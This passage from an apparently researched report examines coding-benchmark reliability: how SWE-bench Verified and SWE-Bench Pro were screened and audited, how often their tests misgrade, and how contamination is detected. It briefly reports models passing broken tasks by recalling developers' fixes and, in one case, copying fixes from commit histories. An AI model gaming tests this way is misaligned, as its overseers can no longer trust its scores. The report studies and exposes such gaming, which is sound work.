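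Ordinary hidden tests check behaviour. Other checks limit which files a patch may change, or confirm that the agent's own tests fail on the old code. If a patch uses different function names from the reference solution, a language model adapts the tests to fit. Another model reviews the style.

Each task's author also has to try to get a deliberately wrong solution accepted, and to write a correct alternative solution and see whether it passes. This is a better safeguard than just adding tests, which checks for only one kind of error.

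At launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. By subtraction, it scored about 87% on the easiest 50, so the score depends heavily on which subset is used. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version of the benchmark that reports two subsets instead of three.

Cognition's claim about FrontierCode's accuracy is hard to assess. In one part of the announcement, Cognition says the benchmark has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro. In another, it says FrontierCode has 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks. The first measure counts only wrong solutions that pass, while the second also counts correct ones that fail. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't easily check the claim. The company also sells a product that competes on such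 benchmarks.

One published task shows how far these criteria go beyond behaviour. The task is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print every warning in a C++ program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function only for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but a later change to `LOG_WARNING()` would affect only the first line, so the patch fails a blocker and scores zero. In an ordinary review, the maintainer could ask for a fix in one comment. FrontierCode grades the patch without that feedback, so METR's caveat also applies to its scores.

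## Checking tasks by hand and auditing them afterwards

FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. A much faster method is to collect tasks with a script and have engineers read them and throw out the bad ones, which takes each reader about 20 minutes per task. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team made SWE-bench Verified this way in 2024, and OpenAI audited it 18 months later.

### How 93 developers screened SWE-bench

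OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how developers with Python experience screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench's 2,294. Three developers rated each task separately. They didn't need to know the project beforehand, but each had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had already labelled.

Annotators mainly judged whether the issue gave enough information for a meaningful attempt and whether every reasonable solution would pass the tests. The table paraphrases the scales in OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*.

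| Rating | The issue | The tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution must do | They accept every possible solution |
| 1 | It has gaps, but there is a sensible reading | They accept most correct solutions but may reject unusual ones |
| 2 | It is vague, and several readings are possible | They may reject perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand without more information | They are too narrow or too broad, or look for something else |

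In one example from the instructions, scikit-learn-14520, a user reports that the `copy` setting has no effect. The tests require a deprecation warning in wording that the developers chose only while discussing the fix. The instructions rate the issue 2 and the tests 3.

OpenAI removed a task if any of its three reviewers gave it a rating of 2 or 3 or reported another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. Across all the tasks reviewed, at least one reviewer objected to the issue description in 38.3% and to the tests in 61.1%. From the about 539 tasks that remained, OpenAI kept as many as possible of those estimated to take over an hour, then drew the rest at random to reach 500.

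The instructions put the question about tests under the heading "False Negatives" and explain it only in terms of correct solutions that might fail. A reviewer who noticed a weak test could report it only through a rating of 3 or the general question about other problems. This probably helps explain why the SWE-ABS tests later rejected previously accepted patches on half of Verified's tasks.

The questions also didn't involve running anything. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems, in some cases because a test needs network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but has since fixed the problems and gone back to using all 500.

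### When reviewers disagree

The reviewers often gave the same task different ratings. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.24 for the issues and 0.41 for the tests, both below the usual minimum of about 0.67 for trusting such labels.

Oliva and colleagues had also tried the procedure themselves. Seven researchers spent 882 hours over seven weeks rating 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, with two people on each task, and did not reach the minimum agreement in any week. Agreement on the tests was lowest when they moved to a project none of them knew well. More training might not have helped much, because people who understand a task equally well can still differ over which solutions are "reasonable".

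Because reviewers disagree so much, the rule for combining their ratings matters a great deal. Suppose half of the tasks are faulty, and each reviewer independently flags 50% of the faulty tasks and 20% of the sound ones.

| Remove a task if | Tasks removed | Sound tasks lost | Faulty share of the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three reviewers flags it | 68% | 49% | 20% |
| At least two of the three flag it | 30% | 10% | 36% |

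These numbers are invented, and others would also fit OpenAI's removal rate. But they show that a benchmark can lose two-thirds of its tasks, including half of the sound ones, and still have faults in one in five of the tasks that remain. OpenAI acknowledged that its rule would remove many sound tasks and accepted this in order to be more confident in the rest.

In practice the remaining share may be higher, because reviewers tend to miss the same things. The instructions warned about tests that rely on a function name introduced by the fix, but all three reviewers passed pylint-4551, whose tests import such a function, `get_annotation`.

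### Broken tasks and hard tasks

With the best open-source harness, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of Verified. OpenAI took this as support for its suspicion that the original had underestimated models' abilities. But some of the rise came from an easier mix of tasks. Reviewers expected 77.8% of the original tasks to take less than an hour, compared with 91% in Verified.

The smaller share of long tasks explains at most about 5 of the 17 points. In the extreme case where GPT-4o solved none of Verified's longer tasks, it would have solved 36.5% of the shorter ones, and with the original mix it would have scored 28.4%. There may also have been a shift towards the very quickest fixes within the under-an-hour group, which this estimate doesn't capture.

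OpenAI makes a similar argument by comparing tasks with the same time estimate. Within these time bands, scores were higher on Verified than on the full SWE-bench, most clearly in the two shortest bands. If Verified were merely easier, scores within each band would have stayed the same, as they seem to have done between the full SWE-bench and Lite.

This is good evidence that the mix of long and short tasks wasn't the main cause, but it doesn't show that all the removed tasks were impossible. Reviewers had to estimate the time as if someone had already cleared up any ambiguity. A vague request that a good programmer could work out from the code might therefore be in the same time band as a clear one, even though it is harder. Removing that request raises the band's score because the task was hard, even though it was solvable.

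GPT-4o's two scores can also be used to estimate how it did on the tasks that the reviewers rejected. Of the sampled tasks, 31.7% passed the screening. If GPT-4o solved 33.2% of those and 16% overall, it must have solved about 8% of the rejected tasks. If the sound tasks among these were as easy as those in Verified, and GPT-4o never passed a broken task, about a quarter of the rejected tasks were sound. That share would be larger if the sound rejected tasks were harder than the ones OpenAI kept. Both scores come from single runs, so these estimates are approximate.

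### The tasks that o3 kept failing

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on each task and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each of these, and another team checked any fault they reported.

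| Verdict | Tasks | Share of the 138 | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on unstated details of the code ("narrow") | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests check unrequested features ("wide") | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| All faulty tasks | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

The 59.4% is the share of audited tasks that were faulty, not the share of all tasks in Verified. The audit covered only the part of the benchmark where one would expect faulty tasks to be most common, and the 82 it found there make up 16.4% of the full 500. All three original reviewers had passed each of the 82.

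The true total is probably higher. A task that o3 solves every time can still have tests that reject other correct solutions, which may be one reason Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 117 tasks. Weak tests are also hard to find by studying failures, because they let incorrect solutions pass.

The audit didn't include tasks that o3 solved reliably for comparison, so it doesn't show how often six engineers looking for faults would report one in a sound task. The second team's check makes such false reports less likely. If all 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the 80.9% record would leave less than three points to gain. But OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it had considered almost impossible, and attributes this to the model having seen the answers in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

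### Auditing the replacement

Five months later, OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first processed the task statements, the tests and the models' attempts for all 731 public tasks. It flagged 286, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two ways.

In one review, agents based on OpenAI's Codex investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and search the repository, which helped them tell a truly missing requirement from one that a programmer could infer from nearby code. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other review, five engineers judged each task from its statement, tests and reference solution before looking at the filter's analysis.

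The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are actually broken and has retracted its recommendation. It now hopes that experienced developers will write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

The engineers' verdicts overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. The two groups differed most over weak tests, which engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and agents in 4.1%. Finding a weak test means imagining a wrong solution that would pass it, and the engineers seem to have been either better at this or more willing to report one.

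The engineers saw only flagged tasks, so the audit doesn't show how many sound tasks they would have called broken. None of the 286 tasks had "not broken" as its most common label, which could mean that the filter was very accurate or that reviewers expected to find faults. The audit may also have missed broken tasks, since no engineer reviewed the 445 that the filter had passed. The 30% is therefore a reasonable estimate with no clear upper or lower limit.

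### How a model can score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score on Pro would be about 73% by the agents' count and 66% by the engineers'. The best model scored 80.3%, or 587 of the 731 tasks. The table shows the fewest broken tasks that model could have passed, assuming it solved every sound one.

| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
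|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Broken tasks passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks where weak tests were the main fault | 30 | 69 |
| Passed despite another kind of fault, at least | 26 | 36 |

At least 8 to 14 points of the 80.3% therefore came from broken tasks. Weak tests explain some of these points, but the last row shows they can't explain all of them, even if the model passed every task with weak tests.

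The rest must be tasks whose tests are too strict or whose statements are incomplete or misleading. A model can still pass such a task by guessing or remembering the developers' choices. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped Pro in mid-June because some models had copied fixes from the projects' commit histories.

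Scores on a benchmark with many broken tasks therefore don't necessarily level off. They can keep rising as models get better at guessing or remembering what the tests check for, and someone who sees only the scores can't tell this from better programming.

### Audits of randomly chosen tasks

A separate audit used Claude to compare the tests with the task statements for 100 random Pro tasks. The most common fault was that the tests barely checked the requested feature. The NodeBB task about registering without an email address and the Flipt task whose tests require the bug both come from this audit. It also found many requirements in the task statements that no test checks, so a model can pass without following all of its instructions.

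Datacurve compared Pro's grading with that of its own benchmark, DeepSWE. VentureBeat reports that the company drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt every task three times. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem.

| Benchmark | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
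| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Datacurve's rejection rate is roughly in line with OpenAI's audit. Excluding tasks whose main fault was weak tests, OpenAI's two totals are 170 and 180 tasks, or 23% and 25% of the benchmark. The rates are close partly by chance, because OpenAI counted tasks while Datacurve counted patches, and a strict test doesn't reject every correct patch.

The website Noqta adds the two error rates, 24% and 8.5%, and concludes that Pro misgrades about a third of all attempts. The sum is correct only if both rates are percentages of all attempts. If instead 24% of correct patches failed and 8.5% of wrong patches passed, the overall error rate must be between 8.5% and 24%.

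Neither reading can hold for the best models on the whole benchmark, because with a 24% rejection rate even a model that solved every task would score only 76%, below the 80.3% already reached. The 30 tasks may have been unusually strict, or newer models may be better at matching the developers' choices. There were 789 Pro attempts, but grading faults come from the tasks, so a few bad tasks can produce most of the errors. If the errors were completely concentrated in a few tasks, the 24% could be off by about 15 points in either direction.

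The 8.5% looks too low. At that rate, wrong patches could add at most 8.5 points to any score, yet the stronger SWE-ABS tests lowered scores on 150 Pro tasks by 16.5 points on average. A model that judges a patch by reading it probably misses some incomplete fixes, and some of the SWE-ABS tests may be too strict. Datacurve also has an interest in the comparison. But its finding that Pro often rejects correct work matches the other audits, and a team that repaired the benchmark as SWE-Bench Pro Verified had to fix narrow tests in at least 45 tasks.

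Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index, which averages several benchmarks. The index score of OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76, overtaking Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other benchmarks. The whole gain came from changing the benchmark, but strict tests may not have been the only reason for the low score on Pro.

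### Using models to find faulty tasks

Oliva and colleagues estimate that making Verified took engineers about 2,265 hours and cost over $170,000, assuming that a fourth person settled disagreements on each task. Their tool, SPICE, prompts a language model three times with the same questions about the issue and the tests, then takes the majority answer. Rating 1,000 tasks this way costs about $5, compared with roughly $100,000 when people do it.

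On 110 tasks, SPICE's verdicts matched those of the majority of human reviewers 87.3% of the time for the issue and 68.5% of the time for the tests, using a different model for each question. Its makers advise having a person check its verdicts on tests, which tend to be too harsh. They also found that when people disagreed with a verdict on the tests, SPICE's three explanations were usually inconsistent with each other, which is a useful warning sign.

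Majority agreement is a more lenient standard than the one OpenAI used for Verified. If two reviewers were satisfied with a task and one was not, the SPICE comparison would count it as sound, but OpenAI would have removed it. The human ratings are also so inconsistent that no auditor could match them perfectly.

Different tools flag different tasks. Wang, Xu and He compared SPICE with their own mismatch checker, PAIChecker, on 644 SWE-Gym tasks. SPICE flagged 143, PAIChecker flagged 281, and both flagged 78. If each tool had picked its tasks at random, the overlap would have been about 62. Removing every task that either tool flagged would shrink the set by 54%.

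Some of the disagreement arises because the tools are designed to find different faults. In one task from Dask, a Python library for parallel computing, only PAIChecker flagged a problem, because the developers' fix had introduced a new bug. In another, only SPICE flagged a problem, because of a difference in a function's name that didn't change what the user had asked for. A task that passes one automated check may therefore still have faults that the check wasn't designed to find.

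*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents Auto Benchmark Audit, a tool that uses AI agents to find faults in benchmark tasks. One agent collects a task's instructions, environment, tests and any records of past attempts. A second agent then looks for faults in each part and must point to the file that shows the problem. Using Claude Opus 4.7, the tool reported a major fault in 14.1% of 5,041 tasks from 24 coding benchmarks, and only minor faults in another 14.2%.

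People confirmed 23 of 25 major faults that the tool reported in Verified, so most of its reports there can be trusted. It is less reliable at finding every fault. With Claude Opus 4.6, it found 14 of the 21 faults that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had independently repaired in a set of version 2.0 tasks, or 17 counting partial matches.

Reading the records of past attempts reveals more major faults than reading the task alone, because some problems appear only when the code runs. It also risks circular reasoning, because the auditor may flag tasks just because models failed them. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on Verified by 9.9%, but this bias would also raise scores. The team tested for it and reports that the models' failures did not account for the additional findings.

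An auditor can also flag a faulty task for the wrong reason. In the pylint-4551 issue, for example, the user includes a picture of the current diagram. An auditor that objected only to the picture would get credit for flagging a faulty task, but its report would not mention the missing function name. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* introduces *Task Verification Bench*, which therefore requires the auditor to identify the right fault. The correct answers come from faults that benchmark builders acknowledged when they released corrected versions.

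By this standard, GPT-5.4 working in Codex found between 35% and 60% of the faults in SWE-bench and two sets of Terminal-Bench tasks. Counting every flag on a faulty task as a success would have overstated detection by up to 54 points. Unexpectedly, when GPT-5.4 could run the tasks, it tended to attribute failures to its own code instead of the benchmark, a mistake that Gemini mostly avoided.

These tools work best as a first pass. They are cheap enough to run on every task, including the ones that models solve, so people can focus on checking the flagged tasks and a random sample of the others. The random sample is needed to estimate how many faults the tools missed.

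### Publishing the audit

OpenAI released all its reviewers' ratings with SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Others have since used them to measure how much the reviewers disagreed and to test automated judges. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that for its two 2026 audits, OpenAI published the totals and a few examples but not the verdict on each task. Outsiders therefore can't check the verdicts or recalculate a model's score with the 82 faulty Verified tasks removed.

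Ganhotra proposes a simple rule: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a ranking would also have to publish

- how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed;
- which unstated names and other details the tests require;
- what the builders did to keep answers out of training data;
- how much uncertainty remains;
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

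The second score can be considerably higher. The average top submission to Verified solved 74% of all tasks but 88% of those that Aggarwal and Hu's judges did not flag. Whoever defines the cleaner subset should do so before testing new models, because otherwise a company could choose the subset on which its own model does best.

Some teams already publish much of this. Ding released the audit program, corrected lists of tests and the details missing from the task statements. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), by the team behind Terminal-Bench, describes audit reports that give each task's fault, the evidence for it and, where possible, a proposed repair. Maintainers can then accept or reject each repair.

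A public list of hidden requirements could end up in training data and help later models pass. Adding the missing details to the task statements largely avoids this, because every model then gets the same information.

Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks, where outsiders can check even less. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on the Expert-SWE benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without explaining what the tasks were or how anyone had vetted them. A company could keep its tasks secret and still publish how many people reviewed each one, how often the reviewers agreed and what share of the tasks they rejected.

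## Answers the model has already seen

Outsiders can't check a benchmark whose tasks are secret, but once the tasks are published, models may be trained on the answers. For most of the benchmarks described so far, the answers were public before the tasks were, because each task was built from a fix that developers had already merged.

A model can learn a fix without training on the benchmark itself. Companies usually train coding models on recent copies of software projects, since older copies would teach them functions that no longer exist. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a recent copy contains every earlier fix that nobody has since removed. Wu, He and colleagues searched for fixes in The Stack v2, a public collection of code gathered up to September 2023. The collection includes all 12 SWE-bench Verified projects and 78.9% of the 500 reference solutions. It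 also includes between 62% and 78% of the solutions for each of five other bug-fixing benchmarks. Release notes, online discussions and copies of the benchmark can also contain the same fixes.

These figures don't measure how much contamination raises scores. A model may not retain a fix it was trained on, and if it does, it may still be able to solve the task without using that fix.

### What models can recall

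One way to look for contamination is to compare a model's scores on older and newer tasks. The original SWE-bench paper found little difference between tasks from before and after 2023, but the models were too weak for this to be reassuring. Claude 2 solved 4.8% of the tasks even when it was given the right files. If there had been 300 newer tasks, it would have solved about 14, with a sampling error of 1.2 percentage points. Memorized answers could therefore have supplied a fifth of its score, or about 1 point, without showing up in the comparison.

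In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Moghaddam gave models the text of an issue without any code and asked which file contained the fault. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), the models were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified but no more than 53% of the time on projects outside SWE-bench. The gap suggests that the models remembered answers, but an experienced Django programmer could also name many of the files, and file names may be easier to guess in some projects than in others.

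OpenAI tested whether models had already seen the fixes themselves. For each Verified task, it used GPT-5 to probe Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and the chat version of GPT-5.2 for up to 15 turns, with GPT-5 adjusting its approach based on their answers. OpenAI used another model to judge how much new detail about the task each answer contained. All three tested models reproduced details of some tasks.

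One of these was the Django username task. Given only its identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the complete two-line fix, including the line numbers. It reproduced the issue less accurately. Grosse had suggested a pattern beginning with `\A`, but Gemini's version of the issue contained the pattern beginning with `^` that the developers later merged.

The published example from Claude is weaker evidence. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy that the developers' fix deleted. Those lines are in the repository that every model receives with the task, so remembering them shows familiarity with Astropy more than knowledge of the fix.

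OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks that each model could recall. GPT-5 had the reference solution while it asked the questions and could have revealed parts of it, although another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. Persistent questioning can also draw out memorized details that a model wouldn't use during normal work. OpenAI does give one example from an actual attempt, in which GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes a parameter name that the tests required but the task statement left out.

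*Schrödinger's Code Repository* reports how often models recall Verified's tasks. Human experts split each issue into pieces and showed them to a model one at a time, starting with the broadest. After each piece, they checked whether the model's answer contained correct details it had not yet been given. Every model tested showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recall of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure includes tasks where the model named only an affected file or function, so some of it may again reflect general knowledge of the project.

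A seemingly simpler check for memorized answers is to compare a model's patch with the reference solution. *SWE Atlas* (2026) did this for successful refactoring work by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and found similarities of 0.16 or less, far below what copying would produce. But Wu, He and colleagues argue that such comparisons can suggest memorization where there was none, and can also miss it. A model can arrive at the same patch from the issue alone, which is likely for a two-line fix, and a model that remembers how a fix works can write it differently.

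### How BenchChecker works

BenchChecker, built by Wu, He and colleagues, tries to determine whether a fix was in a model's training data. It needs only the model's text output, the project's public history and the model's training cutoff date. A task counts as contaminated if it passes two tests.

The repository test checks for signs that the model trained on the project. It uses snippets that recur within the project and end in a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the preceding code. In one project, for example, the names `getOptions` and `enableTypeCheck` often appear together. The model receives the start of a snippet and generates many responses. The test records a hit if any of them contains the missing word.

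A model can also get hits by luck. Let *P*₀ be the chance of a hit on a project that the model has never seen. If the model gets *k* hits on *n* snippets, the probability of doing at least that well by luck is

$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} P_0^{\,i}\,(1-P_0)^{n-i}$$

Suppose a model gets 5 hits on 20 snippets and *P*₀ is 0.10. Luck alone would produce 2 hits on average, and the chance of 5 or more is 0.043. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so BenchChecker would classify the project as part of the training data. With 4 hits, the probability would be 0.13, which is above the threshold.

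The result depends heavily on the choice of *P*₀. Java code is more repetitive than Python, and the best values in the experiments were about 0.2 for Java and 0.08 for Python. At 0.2, the same 5 hits give a *p* of 0.37, and it would take 8 hits to get below 0.05. The formula also treats the snippets as independent, although code from one project tends to be similar. BenchChecker removes near-duplicates to reduce this problem. It also gives more weight to rare and unpredictable words, so its actual calculation is slightly more complicated than this example.

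The patch test checks whether the fix was still in the project when the training data ended. It goes through these steps:

1. Remove comments from the reference solution and standardise its formatting.
2. Find the matching place for each block of the fix in the later copy of the project.
3. Measure how similar the two versions of each block are. If every block scores above 0.7, the fix counts as present.
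4. If the result is unclear, put the later code into the faulty version and run the benchmark's tests. If they pass, the fix also counts as present.

The last step catches fixes that developers have rewritten without changing what they do.

Wu, He and colleagues tested BenchChecker on three open models trained on The Stack v2, a dataset whose contents are known. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector ranks a contaminated task above a clean one. BenchChecker's AUC was around 0.9 across six benchmarks. Four older methods, which rely on the probabilities a model assigns to its words, mostly scored about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

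A high AUC here means that BenchChecker can detect whether a fix was in the training data. It doesn't mean that the model remembers the fix, because the patch test doesn't query the model. When the team examined commercial models, every project passed the repository test for every model, so the patch test alone determined which tasks counted as contaminated.

Having seen a fix often doesn't help. The top ten submissions to Verified all failed 30 tasks whose fixes had probably been in the training data. In 16 of these, they looked for the fault in the wrong place.

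### Scores on the remaining tasks

For the Claude 4 models, BenchChecker classified 326 of Verified's 500 tasks as contaminated and the other 174 as clean. The team then compared each top-ten submission's score on all the tasks with its score on the clean ones.

The ten submissions' scores fell most on tasks that engineers had expected to take one to four hours, dropping by 20% to 29% in relative terms. On shorter tasks, most scores fell by less than 10%. On the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench, scores on medium-difficulty tasks fell by about 40% on average.

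The Verified figures are based on small counts. The best submission, which used ByteDance's Doubao-Seed model, solved 19 of the 42 one-to-four-hour tasks and 9 of the 25 clean ones. At its overall rate, it would have solved about 11 of those 25, so the reported 20% fall is a difference of about two tasks. All ten submissions did worse on the clean tasks, but they attempted the same tasks and seven used Claude 4 models, so their results are not independent.

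The relative fall in score across all difficulty levels shrank from 42.5% for GPT-4, released in 2023, to between 5% and 15% for models released in 2025. Wu, He and colleagues conclude that newer models generalise better. Part of the trend arises because newer models have higher scores, so the same loss in points is a smaller percentage. GPT-4 lost 9.5 points, GPT-4o lost 13.9 and GPT-5 lost 7.4, so from GPT-4 to GPT-5 the loss in points shrank much less than the relative fall did.

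Removing the contaminated tasks did not change the order of the top ten submissions, apart from ties. Contamination can therefore inflate all the leading scores without changing which submission is best.

### Are the clean tasks simply harder?

Clean tasks are longer on average: one-to-four-hour tasks make up 14% of the tasks that are clean for Claude 4, compared with 8% of Verified. To adjust for this, the table weights each model's success rate on clean tasks of each length by that length's share of Verified.

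| Model | Released | All 500 tasks | Clean tasks | Clean tasks, original mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | June 2024 | 62.8% | 51.8% | 55.2% |
| Doubao-Seed | May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |
| Claude 4 | May 2025 | 76.8% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |

After the adjustment, most of the drop remains for the three older models, but it shrinks to between 1 and 4 points for the three newer ones. With fewer than 180 clean tasks, a drop that small could be due to chance.

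Even tasks with the same time estimate may differ in difficulty. A fix counts as present only if all its blocks survive or the later code passes the tests. If each block has an independent 90% chance of surviving, a one-block fix survives 90% of the time and a five-block fix 59% of the time. Clean tasks therefore tend to have longer fixes, which are usually harder to write.

Other errors make the effect of contamination look too small. BenchChecker doesn't search issue discussions or other text, and it can miss a fix that was in the training data but had disappeared from the project by the cutoff date. Some clean tasks also reveal the answer in their own text. All ten top submissions solved 61 tasks whose fixes they had probably not seen, and in 21 of those tasks the issue suggested the solution. *Cross-Context Verification* cites an earlier manual review that found the solution in the issue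 or its comments for about a third of successful SWE-bench patches.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* avoids comparing different tasks by keeping each Verified task and changing its appearance. It rewords the issue, renames the project's own functions and files, reorders the code within files and rewrites the code near the fault. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might be renamed `LedgerSuite` everywhere. The researchers ran the tests to confirm that reordering and rewriting the code had neither fixed the fault nor broken anything else.

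Four models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 6.0 to 14.4 points lower on the disguised tasks. New names had the largest effect of the four changes. On SWE-rebench tasks created after the models' release, the disguise barely changed scores, though the agents needed more steps. If the disguise made every task harder to solve, scores should have fallen on those tasks too.

This is better evidence than the comparison of clean and contaminated tasks, but it doesn't distinguish memory of a fix from knowledge of the project. A programmer who knows Django well would also work more slowly if someone renamed everything in it.

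### Near-duplicates in the training data

Model developers usually search their training data for text that matches a benchmark and remove it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for what these filters miss. They count a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem, even if the wording and code are different. For example, one MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained another function that does this differently.

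Researchers searched 1% of the text from the main training stage of Olmo 3, an open model, and all the text from its later stages. They found semantic duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems in a test set from the contest site Codeforces. Filters that several model developers had described, combined with some standard methods, removed only 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates and 11% of the Codeforces ones.

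To measure the effect on scores, they trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the MBPP problems.

| Training material | MBPP, duplicated half | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Exact copies helped mostly with the problems the model had seen. Semantic duplicates helped about equally with both halves of the problems, so a benchmark builder can't detect their effect by holding back some of the problems. Each of these figures has a standard error of three to four points, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

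The rise on HumanEval weakens the argument that such gains are shallow. Practising on variants of one set of exercises improved results on a different set by nearly 12 points, so the model learned something useful about writing short functions. Spiesberger and colleagues found less transfer on two reasoning benchmarks, but they warn that their comparison tests there were imperfect. They also acknowledge the objection that covering all common tasks in training may be a reasonable goal for AI developers.

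How much contamination researchers find also depends on how they define a duplicate. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) labelled 540 pairs of benchmark and training problems that a search had flagged as similar. In 5.4% of the pairs, the two problems were functionally identical. Including minor variants raises the share to 25%, and including problems that share only the underlying method raises it to 49%. *TRACER* also excludes trivial tasks, such as simple list operations, because they appear in so many tutorials. By that rule, many of the MBPP duplicates might not count. None of this research measures the effect of near-duplicates on repository tasks, where a model still has to fit a remembered method into a large codebase.

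### Using newer tasks

The most common remedy is to use tasks that appeared after the model's training data ended. LiveCodeBench does this with contest problems, and SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live do it with GitHub issues. Tasks stop qualifying as companies release models trained on newer data, and the first SWE-bench-Live tasks are already too old for current models.

A lower score on newer tasks doesn't prove contamination, because the newer tasks may be harder. Comparing two models with different training dates can help separate these causes. The numbers below are invented.

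| Date of the tasks | Model X, trained up to June | Model Y, trained up to December |
|---|---|---|
| Before June | 60% | 60% |
| July to December | 45% | 55% |
| The following year | 45% | 45% |

Models X and Y do equally well except on the tasks from July to December, which only Y could have seen. That suggests a contamination effect of about 10 points. Both models lose 15 points between the oldest and newest tasks, so the other 5 points are probably lost because the newer tasks are harder. Model X's results alone would have made the whole 15-point drop look like contamination.

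New repositories can also contain old code. Wu, He and colleagues ran their repository test on three models, using 580 repositories from a later version of RepoBench. All were created in the last three months of 2023, after the training dates reported by the models' developers. The researchers describe about 15% of the repositories as showing strong signs of memorisation, though their counts for the three models are 78, 82 and 68, or 12% to 14%. One of these repositories collects Java teaching projects, and a project with the same name and similar content had been on GitHub since 2018.

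Up to 29 of the repositories (5%) could pass this threshold by chance, so the evidence of memorisation is solid for roughly 40 to 50. Models completed up to 60% more lines correctly in the repositories that tested positive than in the others. Some of that difference is not due to memory, because repositories full of standard code are easier to complete even for a model that has never seen them.

Builders can also discard material that a model seems to know. For DevOps-Gym, Tang and colleagues removed repositories if a model could continue their code from the opening lines. *SWE Atlas* reports that Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe a similar check on three SWE-bench benchmarks. Anthropic left the flagged tasks out of its headline scores. Excluding such tasks makes a score more credible, but two companies that exclude different tasks are no longer using the same benchmark.

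### Copyleft licences and private code

SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences such as the GPL. These licences let anyone use and change the code, but anyone who distributes a program based on it must generally do so under the same licence. Deng and colleagues argue that this creates a legal barrier to commercial training, so proprietary models are unlikely to have been trained on the code.

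This assumes that companies will leave code out of their training data because of its licence. The code is as easy to download as any other public code, and a company that believes the licence doesn't restrict training has no reason to exclude it. When OpenAI ran its probes on SWE-Bench Pro, it found some contamination, but the cases were much rarer and less serious than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. The licences may have helped, but SWE-Bench Pro is also newer and has longer fixes, which are harder to memorise.

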